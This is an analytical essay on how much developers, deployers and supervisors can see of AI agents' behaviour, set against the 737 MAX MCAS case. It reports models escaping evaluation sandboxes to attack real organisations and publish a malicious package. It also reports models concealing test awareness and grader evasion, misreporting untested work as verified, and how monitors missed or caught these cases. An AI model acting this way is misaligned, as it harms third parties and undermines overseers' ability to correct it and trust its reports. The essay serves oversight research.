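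Rhue and Washington (2020), in *AI's Wide Open*, come closest to making this argument from the aviation case. They treat MCAS as an example of AI that a company released too early. This stretches the term to cover fixed code, but their point is about organisations and does not depend on it. They argue that AI should "be legible to the last person in the chain", and that commercial pressure can influence what a company chooses to document. They also discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. The car had detected a problem on the road but could not alert the driver, who had less than two seconds to intervene.

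Rhue and Washington add that a company can easily shift blame to individuals when it relies on them to override a machine but gives them no realistic chance of doing so. They think Boeing did this, and that even well-prepared pilots would have had only seconds to react. That overstates how little time pilots had. The Lion Air crew kept countering MCAS for about six minutes without knowing what they were dealing with.

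Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reach a similar conclusion about agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, without using the aviation case. They write that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that users now carry nearly all of the burden. Companies and policymakers tell people to check an agent's work for mistakes but give them almost no means of doing so. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that keeping a person in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

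Brittney Ball, who writes a newsletter about technical documentation, put the objection to Amodei directly two days after his September essay appeared. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), she argued that all four areas he wanted time for, including interpretability, produce knowledge that "stays inside the building". She also quoted his admission that, however long Anthropic's risk reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". "Stays inside the building" is too strong, since she drew her main example from research that Anthropic had published on its website. It is harder to dismiss her narrower complaint that a public finding can still be missing from the documentation users read before they rely on a product.

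Amodei's own proposals mostly widen access for outside evaluators, whose role in the comparison is closer to the FAA's than to the pilots'. He wants them to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, so that they can check whether a company follows the safety practices it describes. By November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with some. Ball reports that these evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, so supervisors could learn something from them.

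Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that the most powerful models be regulated much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model, the government could block or reverse its release, and companies would have to report safety incidents promptly. The proposal covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could make the others worse. An agent that quietly deletes a customer's files would probably fall outside all four. A regulator with the power to refuse approval may also fail to protect the people at the controls. In the case of the 737 MAX, an FAA official agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

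The best objection to the position view is that people can benefit from an inspection without ever hearing about it. A developer that finds and repairs a fault helps every supervisor, and none of them needs a warning about it. Boeing left its fault in place, so the pilots needed to know. Supervisors may also have advantages over the pilots. Many can read an agent's action log, make it wait for approval or try it first on a copy of their files, and no pilot could do anything comparable with MCAS.

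This is a good objection, but it covers only faults that a developer has found and repaired. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions. Somebody therefore has to judge an agent's actions while it works, and catch the faults that the developer missed or chose not to repair. Boeing, too, could have repaired MCAS centrally at any time after its 2012 simulator test. A developer may also be unable to repair a fault in a harness that another company supplies.

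### The controls view

1. A supervisor's job is to notice that something is going wrong and stop it, which does not require knowing the cause.
2. Clear alerts, practised procedures, limits on what the agent may do and a reliable way to stop it make this possible.
3. People have limited attention, and information about a model's internals would use some of it up.
4. Therefore supervisors need good alerts, procedures, limits and controls, and access to internals would do little for them and might do harm.

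The best evidence for this from aviation is the Lion Air aircraft's flight to Jakarta the evening before it crashed. The crew had almost certainly never heard of MCAS either. According to the NTSB, they countered several nose-down movements, noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself, and cut the power to its motor. When the captain restored the power, the problem came back almost at once, so he cut it again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. They stopped MCAS with a procedure that did not mention it. But of the three crews that faced this fault, they were the only one to land safely.

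Limits are more dependable than procedures because they do not rely on anyone recognising the fault. The MCAS on the Air Force tanker could make only one movement per activation, whatever its sensors reported. Similarly, a harness might restrict an agent to one folder, keep copies of every file it changes, and ask for approval before the agent sends anything outside the company. Such limits work even against faults that nobody has discovered, which inspection and documentation cannot do.

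The FAA's rules for alerts already required roughly what the controls view recommends. The NTSB cites a regulation requiring alerts to give the crew the information to identify a problem and decide what to do, and to stay clear when several occur at once. The accident crews instead received accurate warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but these were side effects of the faulty sensor, and the Lion Air pilots spent time on the checklists for them. The NTSB recommended tools that would rank failures and make them clearer, not a fuller description of the software.

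Mitchell and colleagues, who study agents, support the claim about attention. They describe an agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls as dense, lengthy and faster than a person can follow, and warn that users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. However, they don't conclude that supervisors should see less. They want developers to slow people down at important moments and help them regain their grasp of what the agent is doing, and they want deployers to train supervisors and rotate them before they tire.

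Limits and stop controls also work only on an organisation's own agents, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. When those agents deal with agents belonging to suppliers, customers or strangers, some failures arise between them, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. The report cautions that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last.

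Mica Endsley made the strongest objection when she testified to Congress in December 2019 for a professional society of human-factors specialists. Some engineers assume that pilots need less information when automation is doing the work, but Endsley (2019) wrote in *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* that "the reverse is actually true". She argued that automation is most likely to confuse people when it acts without their instruction, when they do not know how it behaves in different situations, and when it gives them little feedback. All three were true of MCAS. Without some idea of how a system works, a person may not know which alert matters or which procedure applies.

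A procedure can also be insufficient even when a crew uses it. The Ethiopian pilots, who flew four months after Boeing's first bulletin, appear to have cut the power to the stabilizer. By then the stabilizer was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Shortly before the crash they seem to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Someone who holds the controls view can accept most of this. Endsley asked for information about what the automation is doing, what state the aircraft is in, and whether the automation is working properly. She did not ask for pilots to read the source code. Similarly, a supervisor could know that an agent sometimes reports failed tests as passed, and see a warning when it skips one, without knowing anything about its activations. But accepting this means giving up part of the original argument, because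 supervisors would need to know more than how to stop the agent, and somebody would have to tell them how it tends to fail.

Boeing's reasoning was similar to the controls view, since it argued that pilots could deal with an MCAS failure by recognising a runaway stabilizer. Air Facts Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX* describes the company as following an old practice of using pilots "as a critical element of the system", instead of making the system reliable enough to do without them. That practice can be sound if the pilots have what they need to do their job. Boeing did not tell them MCAS existed, and it provided no alert for it, no procedure that named it and no limit on how many times it could act. The controls view proposes leaving out the details because the supervisor has good alerts and firm limits. Boeing supplied neither, so its failure is weak evidence against a version that does.

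### Where the views part

The three views part on four points, and evidence can help with each.

The access view assumes that access reveals the faults that matter, and Boeing's case raises doubt about that. Boeing could have simulated a faulty sensor, but its simulator tests left this out because, as the company told the NTSB, they were about pilots' responses "regardless of underlying cause". A developer could likewise run millions of tests on its model and leave out the situation that later causes harm, although it can test far more situations than Boeing could.

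The three views differ on whether knowledge gained from a model's internals will reach supervisors, and on how much that matters. Holders of the position view expect most of it to stay with the developer or in documents that supervisors never open. On the access view, this matters less, at least for faults that developers repair themselves. On the controls view, supervisors need only a small part of it, mainly how the agent tends to fail and what its limits are, but whoever sets up the harness needs that part too.

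Proponents of the controls view and people who think the remedy is simply to disclose more disagree most about whether disclosure helps those who receive it. That probably depends on what they receive and when. Reading a paragraph about MCAS in a training course is different from reading it during a stall warning. Endsley thought that even a good written description was not enough, and that pilots also needed practice in detecting and diagnosing the failure.

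**Who must pass on the information.** Boeing, the FAA and at least one airline each had some information about MCAS that line pilots lacked, and each could have treated informing them as someone else's job. An agent may involve even more parties, since its model, harness and rules of use can come from three different organisations. Rhue and Washington assign the duty to the maker. Mitchell and colleagues divide the work of supporting supervisors between developers and deployers, while Amodei's proposals concern developers' duties to evaluators and the government. Reid and colleagues try to identify who can act on each risk, and find that nobody can act on some of them.

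## What developers have learned from inspecting their models

The case for the access view depends on what developers find when they inspect their models. Anthropic's 2026 publications are a fair test because they describe at length what the company missed as well as what it found. Anthropic chose what to publish, and other developers may do better or worse, but a company has little reason to invent its own failures.

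### How a developer looks

To learn what a model is representing, researchers run it on a piece of text and record the activations. These numbers are hard to interpret. One of Anthropic's tools, the template lens, translates them one word at a time. Researchers gather many passages in which a word such as "perhaps" comes next, and average the activations just before it. They then measure how closely a new activation resembles that average. A close match suggests that the model is representing doubt, even if the sentence it then writes is confident.

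Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a paragraph of ordinary English. The paragraph is much easier to read than a set of word scores, but Anthropic warns that it sometimes contains made-up claims. Anthropic's researchers take a result more seriously when both tools indicate the same concept.

Even an accurate translation shows only that some information is present, not that it affects what the model does. To test whether it does, researchers strengthen or suppress the pattern for a concept while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, describes such a test on Mythos 5. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of being graded, it communicated differently in coding tasks. This is better evidence than a translation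 alone, though the suppressed pattern may also carry other information.

Researchers can also rerun the model from some step in an incident's transcript with a detail changed, which Anthropic calls resampling. This can show what the model's behaviour depends on without anyone having to interpret its activations. However, the edited details and simulated replies never quite match the original environment. The transcript also still contains the model's earlier actions, which may make it more likely to continue the same way.

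Anthropic inspects its models mainly by reading their raw reasoning. Its researchers place the most trust in this method and in stopping the model to ask it questions, because they have more experience interpreting text than activations. Both methods depend on the model giving an honest and complete account, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. Mythos 5's reasoning was also denser, more jargon-heavy and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

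Training can make a model's raw reasoning less informative. If the training process scores the reasoning as well as the result, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this scoring had happened by accident in a fraction of its training runs. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various problems, including some tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

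A developer has far more transcripts than its staff could read, so it searches them with classifiers, which are programs that sort each transcript or action into categories such as harmless and suspicious. Many classifiers are language models given written instructions. They can process millions of records, but they search only for what their instructions describe, and people can check only a small part of their classifications.

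### What models represented but did not write

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, interpretability tools detected that the model suspected a test but did not say so in writing, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed these cases.

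The tools also revealed internal signals of "strategic manipulation" and concealment that did not always show in the model's responses, according to an Anthropic researcher quoted by TechRadar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but left this out of its written reasoning. Anthropic said that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and the final model was much better.

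Mythos 5, which followed in June, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. A developer could not easily tell from its behaviour alone whether the model had failed to recognise that an action was out of bounds, or had recognised it and gone ahead. Anthropic's analysis of the internals pointed to the model having recognised it. A clearer instruction might help a model that misses a boundary but would do little for one that ignores it.

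These findings are only as reliable as the tools, and nobody can check the 29% directly because no independent record exists of what a model suspected. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called its interpretability work on recent models "limited" and treated it as extra reassurance. It relied mainly on tests of behaviour, checks on the training data, use of the model by its own staff, and experience with earlier models.

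### The search for a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit quirks in the programs that score a model's answers during training, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. Four teams, unaware of the flaw, had three days to find it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model text and read its replies, failed.

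This is some of the best evidence for the access view, but it does not show how much the internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The comparison group was also very small, since only one team lacked access. Developers have both the internals and the training data for their own models. An outside evaluator with access to the internals but not the data would have less to work with.

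Mythos 5 was a harder case, because nobody had planted anything. Anthropic tested the model extensively before its release and found reckless behaviour, but nothing as serious as what it later found in its own evaluation transcripts.

### The transcripts that nobody had read

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems. In one common test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and entered the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar.

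Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in 141,006 evaluation runs, in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error in an outside company's test environment had left one open. The models were also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that the released versions have.

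Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it mistook for its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.

The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, but nobody looked for evidence of them until OpenAI's disclosure. Once Anthropic's staff started looking, they identified all three by the next day, using company records that were not hard to understand. Anthropic later said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally relied on automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching at the time could have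 stepped in.

The July search also missed an incident. In August, Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set of runs with internet access that the search had overlooked. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outside party's systems. Anthropic had held the record for about seven months. Information can go unused like this at any large company. At Boeing, the chief engineer on the 737 MAX did not know about a simulator result that his colleagues had recorded six times.

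Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. These included records from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, other evaluations, training, and subagents (agents started by another agent). Anthropic does not describe them as records of customers' use, so the search is not evidence of how agents behave at other companies. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

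Anthropic already knew about all four incidents by the time of this search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presented the search as what it took to find them. The article is more convincing when it observes that almost no other developer could search on such a scale, and that even Anthropic needed until August to find something from January. The result of the search is fairly reassuring about the company's internal records, though less so because a Claude model judged whether other Claude models had misbehaved.

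### What replaying the incidents changed

In July, after reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions). The models had written that the systems they reached were part of an exercise, and Anthropic's own instructions gave them some reason to think so. The company was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being prompted.

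A longer investigation, which Anthropic published in September, undermined both judgements. Researchers reran the research model many times from the point where it had recognised a real company. It backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Nobody could have learned that by rereading the transcript, and people outside Anthropic could not have run the test because the company has not released the model.

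The researchers then looked at how Mythos 5 had treated the evidence that it was on the real internet. They showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described new evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the signs, but something about the preceding hours of work made it read them differently.

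In another test, the researchers added signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in roughly 45% of replays either way. It reliably dropped its original plan only when the output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

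A simple reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model in 90% of replays when the model read it immediately before acting, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The researchers suspected that a model tends to continue a course of action because it has already begun it.

Anthropic concluded from this that the models had reasoned in a biased way, choosing interpretations that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It did not regard these faults as a new type of problem, because it had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards. It also admitted that it should not have relied on the model's own statements to make strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

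Interpretability contributed less to these conclusions than the replays did. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens gave slight evidence in the same direction, registering words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

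The researchers also stopped the model to ask whether it was doing any harm. In 103 of the 2,430 answers that denied harm, about 4%, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalising. But the model was writing out an argument for why its actions were harmless, so the tool may just have been describing that text. Anthropic called its interpretability results inconclusive on their own. The developer's main advantage in this investigation was being able to rerun the model, whereas Amodei's comparison with an MRI scan suggests that it is being able to see inside the model.

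Controlling the training process also helped Anthropic, though it could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It could compare two versions of Mythos 5, one of which it had trained on extra tasks meant to teach appropriate limits. Some tasks of this type, for example, are impossible to complete and reward the model only for accepting that. Anthropic released the version trained without the extra tasks because employees found it more usable and the safety tests showed only a small difference between the two.

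Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more bias, the copy averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. This improvement supports the access view's claim that a developer can repair what it finds, though the repair came in later models and was far from complete.

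### Whether the monitors would have noticed

Anthropic also ran two existing monitors over the transcripts of the first three incidents. The offline monitor reviews transcripts after the event, while the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode checks actions before the agent carries them out.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions, and about 50% when it could not see the model's reasoning | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
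| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Research model | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had written about the harm | Would have blocked 7% |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Removing the reasoning solved that problem, but it would have made the monitor worse at catching the research model, whose actions alone did not show that it was causing harm. A developer therefore cannot simply trust the reasoning or ignore it. A person reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have seen the same argument and might well have accepted it.

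The auto-mode figures are shares of actions blocked, and an agent can succeed even if some of its actions are blocked. But Anthropic found that when the classifier blocked Mythos 5, the model usually tried only simple variations and was blocked again. The company thinks auto mode would broadly have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 attacks. The research model's figure may be low because the classifier was instructed not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise.

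Anthropic has since built monitors that watch evaluations and training as they happen, and reports that they reliably catch all the behaviour in question. But it designed them after the incidents to catch this sort of behaviour, so their success is weak evidence that they would catch faults nobody has yet seen. A monitor also helps only if people believe its warnings. When Anthropic's automated checks flagged defective training tasks, human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

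Monitoring can work well when people act on what they find in time. In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that did not mention one. They took this as a sign that it had learned to please graders, so they discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the behavior appeared. Users could not have made this correction themselves and did not need to know about it when they used the released model.

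### Models that recognise tests

Given the same sensor readings, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer in a test just as it did on the accident flights, but an AI model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, names this as a limitation of the company's evidence. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may know more about how the company monitors them. They could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, whether or not someone told them to.

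Access to internals helps with this problem because researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test, even when it does not write this down. They can also suppress that recognition and see whether the model behaves worse, as Anthropic tried with Mythos 5. Looking for these signs is only a partial remedy, and Anthropic acknowledges that its measurements of recognition are imperfect. Without access, though, an evaluator would have to guess from the model's text whether its good behaviour in a test would continue outside it.

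In the summer's incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test, which made the incidents harder to reproduce safely. In the simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only when it reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake. In 76% of the runs where it took such actions, it considered the whole environment simulated. In the rest, it thought the systems were real but the people or accounts on them were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was a simulation.

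All three were right about that, as Anthropic pointed out, so the results don't show what they would do to a system they thought was real. More realistic simulations would help, but they are hard to build. For example, another AI model writes the messages from the supposed humans in these tests, and the model under test may notice.

Even without this difficulty, tests can leave out the situation that matters, as Boeing's did with the faulty sensor. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. It has since added such exercises and expects that other gaps remain.

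### METR's review

Anthropic's published estimates of the risk from its models rose over the year. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 the company still called the risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

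By August the rating had moved from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the 186-page report. It also reports that Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which affected its assessment of chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists another disclosure from the same report, a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

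METR reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment. It had already run a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

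METR acknowledged that its review was fairly light. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models or transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under a separate agreement that Anthropic had announced in September, METR was to investigate the evaluation incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees allowed to share confidential information.

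If the reviewers are right, the low rating depends mostly on what the models cannot yet do and will become harder to defend as they improve. The rating also concerns catastrophes, whereas the person supervising an agent usually has more ordinary failures to worry about. Anthropic found many of these just by having its own staff use Mythos 5. The system card lists cases in which the model reported a software release as healthy without checking properly, claimed to have tested work from end to end when it had not, and tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

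## What deployers and supervisors of AI agents are shown

Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 relied on the model's activations, its raw reasoning, and replays that began in the middle of an incident. A company that deploys a Claude model receives neither activations nor raw reasoning, and it can replay an agent's work only with restrictions. The person who supervises the agent often sees even less, because the harness determines what appears on the screen. The deployer and supervisor can be the same person, such as a programmer who pays for their own Claude Code subscription.

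### From the weights to the screen

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rent out their leading models through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to a model and receives its output. The customer never gets the weights, and the response contains no activations. It contains text, instructions for tools, and a count of the tokens the model processed. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

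Customers might expect access to the model's raw reasoning. According to *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026), markers in the model's output separate this reasoning from the final answer, so a developer could easily send both.

As of November 2026, no setting gives customers the raw reasoning of Anthropic's models, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for customers. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic's newest models return no readable reasoning by default, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models returned a summary unless the customer turned it off. On several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, customers cannot turn off the reasoning itself.

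The response includes a complete, encrypted copy of the reasoning. An agent needs this copy because the model stops each time it calls a tool. The deployer's software runs the tool and sends back the result with the encrypted reasoning, unchanged. Anthropic's servers then decrypt the reasoning so that the model can continue. The deployer's systems therefore receive, store and return the full reasoning, but nobody at the deployer can read it.

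OpenAI and Google have nearly the same arrangement. OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra and its other hosted models. It returns a summary only to customers who request one, and may first require them to verify their organisation. Google's guide to the Gemini 3 models says that they also return only summaries, and only on request. *Gemini thinking* describes a newer Google API in which every reasoning step includes an encrypted version, but the summary is optional and may be empty.

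Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas. This may well be true, but customers cannot check the accuracy of summaries because they have no original to compare them with. A supervisor could also easily mistake a first-person summary for the model's own words. In a sample from OpenAI's guide, someone asks for the capital of France, and the summary describes, in the first person, wanting to add a hint of the city's charm while keeping the answer brief.

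Reasoning summaries have also gone missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply on the company's behalf acknowledged that its o3 models sometimes omitted summaries that customers had requested, particularly when the request included tools. Those models are now old, and OpenAI had already improved the process for GPT-5. But a model needs tools to act as an agent, so the summaries were especially likely to be missing when a supervisor would have had most use for them.

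Customers pay for a model's reasoning even when they cannot read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the June 2026 version of the same guide, includes a sample response with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning and 162 are everything else. The customer therefore cannot read about 86% of the output they are billed for. This sample is illustrative and does not represent an average. OpenAI says that a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. With 20,000 reasoning tokens and the same 162 others, the unreadable share would be 99%. The customer misses less than these percentages suggest, since much of the reasoning may be routine checking and a summary can recover some of the rest.

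Customers can use a limited form of the replays that Anthropic learned so much from. A deployer can rerun a task from the beginning with different instructions, as often as it is willing to pay for, or add a message to the end of a saved conversation and see what the agent does next. It is harder to change something earlier, such as an old tool result, to see whether the agent would have behaved differently. On its newest models, Anthropic checks whether the conversation before each piece of reasoning has changed, and may reject the request if it has. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI removes the reasoning that followed the edit, so the model continues without some of the thinking behind its earlier actions and the experiment no longer reproduces the original situation.

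The deployer has a much better view of the action log, because the model has to write each tool call in readable form for the harness to carry it out. Deployers can also attach hooks, small programs that run before or after a tool call and can block it. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) noted in the changelog for Claude Code that deployers who build their own agents with its tools can now have an action blocked, rather than allowed, when a hook fails. The deployer may know more than the developer about what an agent did, because the developer's computers process the tool calls and whatever results the harness sends back, but the developer can't see from these what else a command did to the deployer's files.

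The table shows who can normally see each layer.

| Layer | Developer | Deployer of a closed model | Deployer of an open-weight model | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Activations | Yes, if it records them | No | Yes, if it runs the model itself and records them | No |
| Raw reasoning | Yes, if it keeps the data and may read it | Only an encrypted copy | Yes | Not with a closed model; otherwise only if the deployer shows it |
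| Reasoning summary | Yes | If it requests one | If it has one made | If the harness displays it |
| Action log | The parts that reach the model, if it may read them | Yes | Yes | If the deployer gives access |
| Screen display | Designs it, if it also makes the harness | Can change some settings | Can change some settings | Yes |

### A deleted folder, seen from three places

Suppose an employee asks a Claude agent to tidy up a software project, and the agent decides to delete a folder named "old_data". The messages in this example follow the format in Anthropic's guide.

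The model first writes its reasoning on the developer's side. It writes that nobody needs the folder because no code in the project refers to it. It does not mention that another department's software might use the folder. Anthropic's staff could read this reasoning if the company had kept it and the customer's agreement allowed them to. They could also rerun the model, record its activations, and look for signs of doubts it did not write down.

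The deployer's software then receives a message in up to three parts. The first is the reasoning, which is blank except for the encrypted copy. The second may be a progress update, which describes what the agent has found and what it will do next, but is blank on default settings. The third is the tool call, with the exact command to delete "old_data". A deployer can turn on progress updates without turning on reasoning summaries, and a supervisor might then read that no code uses the folder and that the agent is about to delete it.

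Progress updates are the closest thing to an explanation that Anthropic's newer models write for the person watching. A model may skip them, and Anthropic says its models write fewer in long chains of tool calls and when the deployer has set them to work harder on a task. The deployer receives a shortened version, usually a sentence or two, while the full note goes back to the model in encrypted form.

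If the harness asks for approval, the supervisor sees the command and can allow or refuse it. In auto mode, a second model usually makes that decision, and the supervisor may see only a line recording that the command ran. In both cases, the screen doesn't show that the agent never looked outside the project, which is the weak point in its reasoning. A supervisor who knows that the other department uses the folder might still catch the mistake. The developer lacks this kind of knowledge and could not get it from the model's internals.

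If nobody catches the mistake in time, the supervisor can see from the log what the agent deleted and when. That is enough to restore the folder from a backup and forbid such deletions in future, but not to establish why the agent did it. The supervisor can ask, but the model will write a new explanation after the fact. On several recent models, Anthropic may refuse a request that tries to make the model repeat its internal reasoning in its answer, and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". The deployer has the original reasoning on its own computers, but it is encrypted.

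Some OpenAI customers have an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI sends them the model's reasoning in encrypted form so that they can return it with the next request. Once the task is over, the only copy left may be the one on the customer's computers, which only OpenAI can decrypt.

The supervisor still has more information than the MAX crews did. When an agent asks for approval, its supervisor can read the exact command before it runs, and can usually inspect the changes to each file afterwards.

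How much of this a supervisor sees depends on many small choices in the harness, some of which show more and others less. According to Claude Code's changelog, since October 30 a supervisor reviewing recently blocked actions cannot approve one that is too long to read in full on the screen. On November 3, Anthropic added a notice for when the automatic check gives no answer about a subagent's action. Previously, the main view did not show these cases. On November 9, Claude Code stopped asking for permission when a "mod", an extension to Claude Code that Claude itself can write, makes its own tool calls, even if the supervisor has set a rule to ask. Rules that forbid an action still apply.

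The people who make Claude Code have largely stopped approving individual actions by hand. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu recalled that she used to read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often said no. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar said he could hardly remember approving requests by hand. The team now relies more on reviewing finished work. Automated reviewers do much of this, but a responsible person still checks every change to the most critical parts of the product. The team members are expert users with extensive tests, and they built up the automated review over more than six months. A deployer that copied their habits without the tests would take a larger risk.

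### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Early in 2026, Anthropic reduced what Claude Code displayed by default. The program had previously listed the name and number of lines of each file the agent read. Version 2.1.20 replaced the list with a line such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the details. In *Claude Code hid file-access data*, Sawers (2026) traces the argument that followed to a blog post by a user who called himself Yoshi and thought Anthropic was dumbing the product down.

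Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered the critics on Hacker News in February. He wrote that when Claude Code was first released, the model could run for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days, and a full list of its actions could overwhelm the user. Text terminals also have little room and few ways to make one line stand out from another. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for more than a month before its release, and Cherny said that most users preferred it.

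Critics replied that the new line left out the file names, which were the useful part of the old one. A user who knows only that the agent has read three files cannot tell whether they were the right ones. One chief technology officer said that several unrelated parts of his company's code contained words such as "payment", and that the agent searched the wrong part at least once a day. He wanted to see the names in the first three seconds so that he could correct the agent or turn to other work. Another user had often interrupted the agent after seeing what it was reading, to give it information it lacked.

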